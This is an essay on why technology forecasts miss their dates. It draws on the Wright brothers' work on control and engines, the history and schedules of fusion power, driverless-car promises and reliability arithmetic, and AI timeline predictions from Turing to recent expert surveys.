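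The lecture's findings included a claim that a glider could safely do without a tail, which the Wrights had to retract within a year. When the pilot warped the wings, the side with more lift also met more resistance and lagged behind, so the glider tended to turn the wrong way. For 1902 they added a fixed vertical tail to hold it straight. This helped, but when the glider slipped sideways toward its lower wing, air striking the tail swung it round and into the sand. Orville proposed making the tail movable, and Wilbur proposed connecting it to the warping wires, so that one movement of the pilot's hips worked both. With this rudder the pilot could bank, turn and level out.

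They made between 700 and 1,000 glides that autumn. Wilbur described the season to the Chicago engineers the following June, in a lecture published as *Experiments and Observations in Soaring Flight* (1903). The brothers turned to power only after that season. When no manufacturer would supply a suitable engine, their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one in about six weeks. The propellers were harder because shipbuilders had no theory the brothers could borrow. The brothers instead treated each blade as a wing travelling in a circle and designed it from their wind-tunnel data.

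On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. All four were nearly straight, and the machine kept pitching up and down. They flew their first full circle in September 1904 and only had a machine they could fly at will in 1905, when Wilbur covered 24 miles in one flight. A forecaster could reasonably date "controlled flight" to 1902, 1903 or 1905, depending on whether the machine needed an engine and how well the pilot had to control it.

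### Whether the engine set the date

Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), challenges the view that control was the main obstacle. He had guessed that the first aeroplane would come shortly after engines produced as much power for their weight as bird muscle. He then found that the Wrights' engine was close to that level, and hired a research assistant to collect figures for other engines. The resulting chart shows that engines' power per unit of weight rose over time, and that the first aeroplane flew at about the point when they matched birds. Kokotajlo concludes that the decade in which the aeroplane was invented depended on engines, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

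His case has an advantage over most explanations made after the event, because he chose the variable and the threshold before he saw the full data. However, he already knew when the Wrights had flown, and he concedes that the data are incomplete. Many of the steam figures are for whole locomotives, which makes those engines look weaker than they were.

By Chanute's numbers, engine weight fell from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in 15 years, or about 11 percent a year. The Wrights' engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Someone who knew in 1886 that weight would fall at this rate, and that 15 pounds was enough, could have made a rough forecast of a sufficient engine in about 1898. The Wrights flew five years later, so the forecast would have been good for a span of 17 years. But nobody in 1886 knew either number, and an engineer using the faulty lift tables would have set the requirement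 too low.

Wilbur gave one reason why engines mattered so much. A ship that travels at 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still travel at 4 with a single horsepower, so shipbuilders could begin with weak engines and improve them. But a flying machine that needs 1,000 horsepower to fly at 50 miles an hour cannot stay up with much less than half that power. An 1886 engine with the 12 horsepower the Wrights used would have weighed 720 pounds, almost as much as their whole aeroplane with its pilot.

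However, engines good enough for flight existed before the Wrights built theirs. In the lecture, Wright called an engine of 6 horsepower weighing 100 pounds "entirely practicable" and said that several builders had already made motors at about half that weight per horsepower. He underestimated the power he would need by half, but those motors would still have been light enough. Manly's engine weighed about 4 pounds per horsepower including its cooling water, nearly four times better than the engine that flew. If the date of the first flight depends on whichever component was ready last, that component was control. The engine trend explains why nobody flew in 1880, but the flight came in 1903 rather than a few years earlier because of the work on control and wings.

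Kokotajlo could accept most of this, because a delay of five years still leaves the decade about right. The disagreement is over how hard control was. He writes that in 1895 someone could have made a plausible case that flight control would delay the aeroplane, and would have been wrong, because control turned out to be "insufficiently difficult". The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle business, solved it about three years after they began work in 1899. But George Cayley had sketched a fixed-wing aircraft with a steering tail in 1799, and control took a century if we count from then.

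The 1902 glider needed no engine, and Cayley could have bought the wood, cloth and wire it was made of. Nobody built it earlier either because balance was a hard problem that many able people had failed to solve over decades, or because hardly anyone had worked on it. The evidence favours neglect. Chanute said that engineers had "fought shy" of the subject, and Wright credited three men with nearly all the useful gliding experiments before his own. The lack of an engine may even have caused the neglect, since few people would risk their lives learning to steer a machine that had no prospect of powered flight. In that case, the engine trend also influenced when people started working on control.

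Later aircraft allow another test. French pilots had engines of about 50 horsepower by 1906, but much less control than the Wrights. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris that November. In January 1908 Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in an aeroplane with no roll control, using the rudder to skid round the turn. This supports Kokotajlo, because it suggests that somebody would have flown by about 1908 without the Wrights. The test is not clean, since Chanute had described the Wrights' gliders to a Paris audience in 1903 and the French had tried to copy them. When Wilbur flew banked turns near Le Mans in August 1908, French aviators admitted that they were far behind, despite their strong engines.

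Kokotajlo also claims, more generally, that extra power makes the whole design problem easier. He argues that with engines a hundred times stronger, people could have used very crude designs. He imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight placed low for stability. Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not steady a craft that hangs from rotors, and he has since admitted the mistake. His general point could still be right, but this example does not show that power can replace control, because the craft would still have needed control.

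Real helicopters are harder for him to explain than aeroplanes. In 1907 the Frenchman Paul Cornu briefly got one off the ground with a man aboard, but nobody flew a fully controllable one until the mid-1930s. Engines improved enormously in those three decades, and this helped because stronger engines let people build and test more machines. One commenter on his argument points out that an engine can enable research by giving designers something to experiment with, or substitute for research by making poor designs good enough. Helicopter engines seem to have enabled research much more than they substituted for it.

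### The dates people gave

Contemporary opinion was more divided than the famous quotations suggest. *Sometimes, experts are very wrong* (2025) describes the scientific consensus as overwhelmingly against the Wrights and cites articles by Joseph LeConte in 1888 and Simon Newcomb in 1901 on why human flight was impossible. But Langley, as eminent a scientist as either, had stated in 1891 that he believed the time had come to take up aerial navigation. Chanute quoted him to a society of Chicago engineers in 1897, in *Octave Chanute's Gliding Experiments*. In 1901 the society's president explained to members why the outlook had changed.

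The New York Times editorial that put the flying machine one to ten million years away appeared on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's machine first fell into the Potomac. The paper was making fun of an expensive public failure. The range is so wide, and so far beyond what anyone could check, that the writer can hardly have meant it as an estimate. But the editorial did express a real opinion about the obstacle when it added that inventors would also have to overcome the existing relation between weight and strength in materials. This was the wrong bottleneck, because wood, wire and cloth were already strong enough, as Wilbur knew.

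Wilbur's own pessimistic prediction is harder to interpret. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. In the version that Communications of the ACM quotes, he added that he had "avoided predictions" since then. Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky use the remark to show how badly even an inventor can misjudge his own field.

Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting*, doubts that it shows this. The only evidence he finds is Wilbur's own account seven years later. He suggests that Wilbur may have made the story up to make the achievement sound more remarkable, that his memory may have changed it, or that he may have said it once in frustration without meaning it as a prediction. A commenter objected that Aird had no evidence for any of these alternatives. Aird replied that he had meant to raise some doubt, not to dismiss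 the story.

Wilbur repeated the substance of the story in a legal statement a few years later, which makes outright invention less likely. But in that version he said flight would not come "within our lifetime", and Orville's biographer later gave the figure as a thousand years, so people evidently remembered the number less well than the rest of the story. All the versions are set in August 1901, when the brothers went home with a glider that produced a third of the lift it should have.

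Within weeks, Wilbur sounded more hopeful when he spoke to the engineers in Chicago. He described a practicable engine, guessed that the first flying machines would travel at perhaps 20 miles an hour, and said that only control was still missing. He gave no year, but his conditional forecast, that flight would follow once somebody solved control, was nearly right. A man who had calmly concluded that flight was 50 years off would be unlikely to speak this way, though he may have been trying to sound confident for his audience. His earlier remark about 50 years looks more like an expression of his mood than a forecast. Someone could easily have settled the question by asking him for a probability, but nobody seems to have done so. When Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, a colleague asked what he meant, and he said ten percent.

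### Whether a pessimistic date discourages inventors

The remark did not slow the Wrights for long. They had doubted whether they would ever return to Kitty Hawk, but they were running the wind tunnel that autumn and had a better glider the next year. In Quarter Mile's fictional version, a much less pessimistic date makes them give up.

A pessimistic forecast can provoke someone into doing the work that proves it wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". This irritated Leo Szilard so much that he looked for a way to do it and thought of the chain reaction, by some accounts the next morning. Aird at first thought this link made Rutherford's error less surprising. A commenter replied that it made matters worse, because if confident dismissals regularly inspire people to disprove them, the inventions that experts rule out most firmly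 would be the most likely to appear. Aird partly agreed but expects such cases to be too rare to outweigh ordinary errors and experts' modest accuracy.

These stories are about people who carried on, so they can't show how common discouragement was. The best evidence that it happened is Chanute's introduction, where he spoke of the "odium" attached to flying and said that engineers had kept away from it for years. He was describing a general attitude, and no particular predicted date seems to have caused it.

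Discouragement may also affect funders more than inventors. The Wrights financed their experiments from their bicycle business and needed nobody's approval, whereas Langley depended on public money. After his second crash, newspapers and congressmen ridiculed him, the War Department stopped funding him, and he never tried again. Refusing more money after two failures was not unreasonable, but his engine was excellent, and a sponsor who expected flight within a few years might have paid for a stronger frame and gliding lessons.

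### Two lessons for AI from the same history

Kokotajlo wrote his essay to answer sceptics who often argue that AI as capable as people must be far away because the brain has some feature that AI lacks, such as the ability to learn from few examples. He replies that birds had many features the first aeroplanes lacked, including flapping wings and far better energy efficiency. A missing feature delays a technology only if the technology needs it and people cannot supply it soon after the main ingredients are in place. Aeroplanes needed control, which inventors achieved fairly quickly, but they never needed a bird's efficiency. For AI, he takes the main ingredients to be the size of the system and the length of its training, and the equivalent of bird muscle to be a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

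Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, uses the same history to argue that human-level AI is a long way off. He says deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has already solved AI's equivalent of the engine problem. He compares today's AI to the aeroplanes of 1910, which were crude and dangerous but went on to transform war, trade and travel. He compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no winged aircraft can reach, however much it improves, because getting there takes rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is in AI's case. Chemical rockets might never be powerful enough to leave a planet four times as wide as the Earth and equally dense, and 200 years ago no one could have shown whether they would be powerful enough to leave the Earth.

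Both men admit that the comparison can prove little. Brooks says he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy that fitted them. Kokotajlo calls the history of flight weak evidence and would like a study of other inventions that had a model in nature. One of his readers suggested fusion power, which has the Sun as its model and has taken much longer.

They disagree about whether human-level AI is more like the first aeroplane or the Moon landing, and the history of the first flight can't settle that. If it is like the first aeroplane, a trend in size and training could roughly predict its date, as engine weights did for flight, but if it is like the Moon landing, the same trend measures progress in the wrong kind of machine. A commenter on Brooks's essay objected that there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, whereas AI produces valuable partial results along the way,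 and some of them may turn out to be components of human-level AI.

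## Fusion power and driverless cars: when control takes decades

The Wright brothers learned to control an aeroplane within a few years of starting. Physicists have been trying to control fusion plasmas since the 1950s, and a car drove itself on a German motorway in the 1980s. Yet nobody has built a fusion power station, and driverless cars operate in only some cities. Forecasters can use these two cases to test how well the history of flight applies to other technologies.

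### The triple product

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The leading designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so they join only if they collide at very high speed, which in a reactor requires a temperature above 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, and it loses energy very quickly.

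In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a useful reactor would have to hold on to this energy. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain a measure that grew out of his work, the triple product:

n × T × τ

Here n is the plasma's density, T is its temperature, and τ is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. Physicists give the temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius.

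*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the results of dozens of machines. The machines in the table are all tokamaks, which hold the plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. The last two rows are projections.

| Machine | Year | Density (per m³) | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time (seconds) | Triple product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
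| TFR | 1974 | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.95 | 0.019 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator A | 1978 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.8 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR | 1995 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC | 2027 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 20 | 0.77 | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| ITER | 2039 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 20 | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

The tokamak record rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, doubling every 20 months, which is faster than Moore's law. It has not risen since. Someone who drew a line through the 1969 and 1984 results would have expected a tokamak to reach ITER's projected value in 1991.

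The triple product is also an imperfect measure, because longer confinement can make up for low density but not for the wrong temperature. Below about 4.3 keV, a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates away more energy than it gets back from its own fusion reactions, however well the machine confines it. The American experiment MagLIF reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, higher than any tokamak's, but at only 2.6 keV. TFTR set its record partly by running hotter than a reactor needs to. JET, in England, came closer to breaking even than any other tokamak when it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating in 1997, but it did not set a triple-product record.

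### Why plasma is hard to hold

Any solid wall would cool the plasma, so tokamaks keep it away from the walls with magnetic fields, which charged particles tend to follow. But the plasma also carries electric currents, which change the field. If a column of current bends slightly, the field gets stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the column further out. The Wrights' curved wings caused a similar problem, since a nose that began to drop tended to drop further. A pilot had time to correct this, but a plasma can escape in far less than a thousandth of a second.

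ZETA, a British fusion machine from 1957, held the energy in its plasma for about a ten-thousandth of a second. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of the laboratory, said he was 90 percent certain that particles coming from ZETA were produced by the kind of fusion its designers wanted. Within months his scientists found that instabilities had accelerated a small share of the nuclei, which had then collided and fused, while most of the plasma was much too cool to fuse.

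Tokamaks suppress the worst bends in the plasma with a strong magnetic field running the long way round the ring. They still lose heat to turbulence, small eddies that carry it outward much faster than early theory predicted. Physicists could not calculate these losses reliably, so they built larger machines and measured them. A larger plasma stays hot for longer, much as a full bath cools more slowly than a cup of tea, which is partly why record confinement times rose. Each further gain therefore tended to require a bigger and more expensive machine.

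Engine power was a poor guide to the date of the first flight because it left out control. Fusion's triple product includes much of the control problem, because one of its factors, τ, measures how well the machine holds the plasma's heat. So a chart can track the difficult part of a technology and still give the wrong date.

### From fusion energy to a power station

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers instead of a magnetic field, crushing a pellet of fuel so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart. In December 2022 it became the first machine to release more fusion energy than it delivered to the fuel target. By April 2025 it had released 8.6 megajoules from 2.1 megajoules of laser light, a gain of just over four. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writes that it is still the only machine to have achieved a net gain.

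This gain leaves out the electricity that powers the lasers. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), John Holdren, a physicist and former White House science adviser, estimates that NIF's best shot could have produced about 5 megajoules of electricity, an eightieth of what the shot consumed. NIF also manages at most about two shots a day, while a power station would need around ten a second, or 432,000 times as many. Each pellet cost around $10,000 when Holdren last checked, and would have to cost a few cents for a power station.

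For JET, he starts from a 2023 run that averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power over six seconds. That could have generated about 7 megawatts of electricity, but the machine drew about 500, so it would have needed 70 times more output to break even. This gap exaggerates how far newer tokamaks have to go, because much of JET's electricity went into copper magnets, and superconducting magnets need far less.

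Even a machine with enough gain might not make a practical power station. Fast neutrons carry 80 percent of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion, and they weaken the surrounding structure and make it radioactive. If the owner has to replace parts too often, the electricity will be too expensive. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so the station would have to make its own from lithium while it runs. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power will require a gain of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers, and they consider cost and public acceptance as important as gain. They point out that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products because the companies expect these designs to be cheaper or easier to accept.

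### Seventy years of dates

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. The physicist Peter Turchi recalls many later promises in *Fusion power's future* (2022), a letter to *Physics Today*. He writes that when the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away, and after 20 years it was 20 years away. If the programmes began in about 1952, the predicted date moved from 1972 to 1992 in ten years. This is one man's recollection, and the pattern he describes may be neater than what happened.

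Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 with estimates of how far away fusion was, and fitted a curve to the estimates. The second and third columns of the table give their results for a first demonstration plant, counting back from 2022, and the last column is the sum of the two.

| Years before 2022 | Year | Expected wait | Implied date |
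|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 20 | 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 10 | 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 0 | 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

On these figures, the expected date slipped by 29 years over two decades and then stayed the same for ten years. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is no longer true. Their evidence is thin, because the curve explains only a third of the variation in the answers and the sample mixes technical assessments with offhand remarks. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke, though nearly all concern commercial plants. Takeda also has a stake in the conclusion, since Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away* lists him as chief strategist of a fusion company.

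### Whether money explains the delay

An expert interviewed by Gizmodo says that progress in fusion will be proportional to resources and funding. The best document supporting this view is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, the US government's energy research agency. The planners gave a separate date for each of five levels of effort.

| Level of effort | First demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
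|---|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | might never be built | not given |
| Moderately expanding | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A slower programme would have saved no money overall, because it would have had to pay its scientists for more years. But governments budget one year at a time. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, and within a few years it was cutting the fusion budget. On the "aggressive" path, three more tokamaks were to follow TFTR, each larger or closer to a power station than the last. The United States built none of them. The plan's dates depended on a condition that nobody met, so the missing reactor doesn't refute them. The tokamak record also stopped rising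 in 1995, largely for lack of a larger machine.

The planners thought the date depended on the physics as well as money. On the "aggressive" path, they expected a reactor in 1995 if the physics went well, in 1998 if it went fairly well, and in 2005 if it went badly. If it went worse still, they would reassess and give no date. They also wanted to complete TFTR's successor in 1985, but TFTR did not produce its best result until ten years later. Even a fully funded programme might therefore have had to either wait or build the successor before learning what it needed from TFTR.

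NIF provides a better test, because physics delayed it by ten years after the money had been spent. It cost about $3.5 billion, and its scientists planned to reach ignition by 2012. In September 2013 it was still getting less than 1 percent of the laser energy back. It didn't pass 100 percent until the end of 2022, with the same building and much the same laser energy. Most of the improvement came from making pellets with fewer flaws and crushing them more evenly, which is a problem of control.

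Lack of money therefore explains much of the delay in tokamaks, but nobody can say that enough funding would have produced a power station in the 1990s. The 1976 plan was also a request for funds, so there was a reason to suggest that Congress could secure the date by paying for the work.

### Fusion schedules in late 2026

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), founded in 2018, is building SPARC in Massachusetts. According to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (2026), CFS has raised $4 billion, SPARC is nearly complete, and the company will switch it on in 2027. CFS expects its first power plant, in Virginia, to supply the grid in the early 2030s.

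Other companies have also set dates. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a $1 billion campus in New Mexico in August 2026, and aims to produce more fusion energy by 2030 than its machine stores at the start of a shot. TecnoAndroid's *Fusione nucleare, Helion venderà energia a Microsoft già nel 2028* reports that Helion Energy has agreed to sell Microsoft electricity from a fusion plant in 2028. Helion's prototype has heated a plasma to 150 million degrees, but temperature is only one of the three factors in the triple product.

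The public projects are much slower. ITER, which an international partnership is building in France, is due to run on deuterium and tritium in 2039. A few years ago, the official date was 2035. TecnoAndroid reports that commercial plants based on ITER are not expected before the 2060s.

Some of this spread comes from comparing different events. SPARC could produce more power than it takes to heat the plasma, but it is not designed to generate electricity. Pacific Fusion has set itself a stricter test, but passing it would not require a power station either. Holdren says in the Belfer Center article that he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, and he could win that bet even if SPARC starts on time and works perfectly. Helion's contract will provide the earliest clear test of a private company's target date for producing electricity.

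### What the car companies promised

Brooks remembers a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars through mock city streets. Several cars finished, and people began to think the technology was practical. In 2012 Brooks rode down a California highway and back in one of Google's cars. A few years later, the heads of several companies were giving dates for the arrival of driverless cars.

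| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began a small taxi service in 2025, at first with an employee in each car |
| Ford, August 2016 | cars without steering wheels, in large numbers, in taxi services by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
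| General Motors, November 2017 | large taxi fleets in big cities in 2019 | its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |

These famous missed forecasts came from companies that wanted investors and engineers, so they don't show what the average specialist believed. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat, so a forecast that the public could hail a driverless car somewhere in America by the end of 2020 would have been correct.

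The companies' forecasts were much further off on scale. By 2026, according to Brooks, Waymo had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. That is about one in 70,000 of the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the United States. The service also had problems. On one ride, the car dropped Brooks somewhere other than his house, although he spent over 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

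### Failures per million miles

A car that handles 99 percent of miles without a mistake still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million miles. At 99.9 percent it makes 1,000, and at 99.99 percent it makes 100, or about one for every year of an average American's driving. Human drivers in the United States have roughly two police-recorded crashes per million miles. Most mistakes don't cause a crash, but a driverless car has nobody on board to correct them.

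Each of these steps removes nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes, and each can take much longer than the one before because the remaining causes are rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car at first makes 100,000 mistakes per million miles. Nine kinds of situation, such as ordinary left turns, each cause a mistake once every 100 miles. Another 90 kinds each cause one every 10,000 miles, 900 kinds every million miles, and so on. Engineers can fix a problem only after the car has encountered it. Driving five times the average distance between occurrences of a situation gives them a more than 99 percent chance of encountering it.

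| Kinds of situation | Each appears once every | Mistakes they cause per million miles | Miles to meet nearly all of them | Reliability once fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 miles | 90,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 90 | 10,000 miles | 9,000 | 50,000 | 99.9% |
| 900 | 1 million miles | 900 | 5 million | 99.99% |

In this example, getting from 99 to 99.99 percent takes about 10,000 times as many miles as reaching 99 percent, and the engineers have to fix 990 problems instead of nine. Fifty test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover the first 500 miles in two and a half hours if they drove around the clock, but would need 1,000 days to cover 5 million. A company that charted its first few weeks of progress would have expected to finish far too soon.

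Real driving might be easier than this. Engineers can create rare situations in a simulator, and one improvement may handle many kinds of them, since a car that has learned to avoid a fallen ladder may also avoid a fallen mattress. But a fix can cause new mistakes elsewhere.

Proving that the car is safe takes many miles as well. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on the road. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving m million miles without a death would be e^(−m/80). That chance falls to 5 percent at about 240 million miles, so a company would need roughly that many miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars were safer than human drivers. Fifty test cars would take over 130 years to drive that far. A fleet of 4,000 taxis driving 150 miles a day each would take 400 days, but the company needs to be fairly sure the taxis are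 safe before it can put that many on the road.

Waymo avoided part of this problem by narrowing the task. Its cars drive only in areas it has chosen and mapped, and its staff can help a car that gets stuck, so the cars don't have to handle every situation on every American road. This is why the service could open in some cities even though nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

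### Why control came sooner for the aeroplane

Unlike engineers working on driverless cars or fusion, the Wrights could leave most of the control to a person. They needed wires and a rudder that responded well, and the pilot supplied the eyes, judgment and reflexes. Driverless car engineers have to replace those abilities. Fusion scientists can't rely on a human operator because a plasma becomes unstable faster than anyone could react.

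People also judged the Wrights by an easier standard, counting 59 seconds of nearly straight flight as success. By that standard, the self-driving car succeeded near Munich in the 1980s. Airlines did not carry large numbers of passengers until the 1930s, some three decades after the first flight, and the wait from the Munich car to the Phoenix taxi service was about as long. Driverless cars seem to have developed much more slowly than aeroplanes mainly because people compare the everyday use of driverless cars with the first demonstration of the aeroplane. Fusion has in fact developed more slowly, since 70 years of work have not yet produced even a demonstration power station.

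Engineers also differed in how quickly they could learn from mistakes. The Wrights could rebuild a glider between seasons and try it hundreds of times in an autumn. The 1976 fusion planners allowed six or seven years for each new tokamak and needed several in a row. A driverless car is easy to test, but its most important mistakes are so rare that engineers may drive for months without seeing one.

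A forecaster could have noticed much of this in advance. The 1976 plan listed the machines and how long each would take. By 2016 anyone could look up how rarely people crash and work out how many test miles driverless cars would need. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his eldest son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. In March 2016 he told an audience in Texas that the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on the place, because the cars would come first to cities with good weather and easy roads. That range was a much better forecast than a single year, and he gave it several months before Ford and Lyft made their forecasts.

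But the same reasoning would have failed in 1900. Lilienthal had managed only five hours of gliding in five years before a crash killed him, so learning to balance looked slow and deadly. The Wrights then found a safer and cheaper way to practise, which nobody could have predicted from Lilienthal's record. CFS is attempting something similar with new superconducting magnets that produce much stronger fields. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, doubling the field allows 16 times as much fusion power from the same volume. SPARC is therefore designed to reach nearly the same triple product as ITER in a far smaller machine, with four times the density and about a fifth of the confinement time. If it works, Kokotajlo's argument that more power makes control easier will also apply to fusion, and the next machines may take years instead of decades.

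## How these errors distort expectations about AI

The mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the first AI timelines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He described a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers would do so well that an average interrogator "will not have more than 70 per cent. chance of making the right identification" after five minutes. He thought this would take a billion binary digits of storage. Desktop computers had about that much memory by 2000, but no program could pass the test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests of this kind, and interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Turing was about right on the hardware, but he expected the program up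 to 25 years too early.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work" a man could do. That deadline passed in 1985, and machines still can't do everything people do for a living.

### Twenty years ahead

Many later forecasters chose a span like Simon's. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. The dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of them were between 16 and 25 years after the forecast.

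A cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

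A forecaster can also honestly keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Someone who gives AI a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any year, no matter how long people have worked on it, will always have a median forecast about 20 years away, because 0.966 to the power of 20 is about one half. But this forecaster must believe that decades of research have brought AI no closer, and few researchers would accept that.

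Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column showing how each person arrived at a prediction as if it showed whether the person was an expert. Brooks and Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could spot the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

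Armstrong then did a rough recount with the forecasters sorted into four groups.

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but the AGI researchers may be more optimistic only because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. The cluster also looks weaker than it did in 2012. In the recount, 36 percent of the forecasts fell within a 15-year window, the same share that had fallen within a ten-year window before, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same predictions.

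The 2012 paper also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest and found an "uncanny similarity" in how far ahead they looked. This similarity is weak evidence about the later forecasts. A twenty-year forecast from 2010 could still be right, even though it has the same span as a failed one from 1965. Forecasts made in 2010 with spans of 16 to 25 years give dates from 2026 to 2035, which many forecasters now consider reasonable.

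Armstrong and Sotala's reason for distrusting these dates has held up better than their statistics. They distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, which takes insight. Many forecasters in the database argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain in some respect, such as operations per second. This treats AI as pure grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that the forecasters often gave no reason to think new ideas were unnecessary. Turing's billion digits of storage were an early example.

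### Capability forecasts that were too slow

Some recent forecasts of what AI systems can do have had the opposite fault. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030.

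OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The final result for this question will therefore be at least 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so AI reached the level predicted for 2030 about five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. In a September 2025 paper, it had found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older tests.

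The programming result is less dramatic than the percentages make it seem. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the best systems had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 percent corresponds to about two problems, so they were wrong by about three. With so few problems, a score of 33 percent is compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 58 percent. The reader also noted that the earlier systems had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI had solved before.

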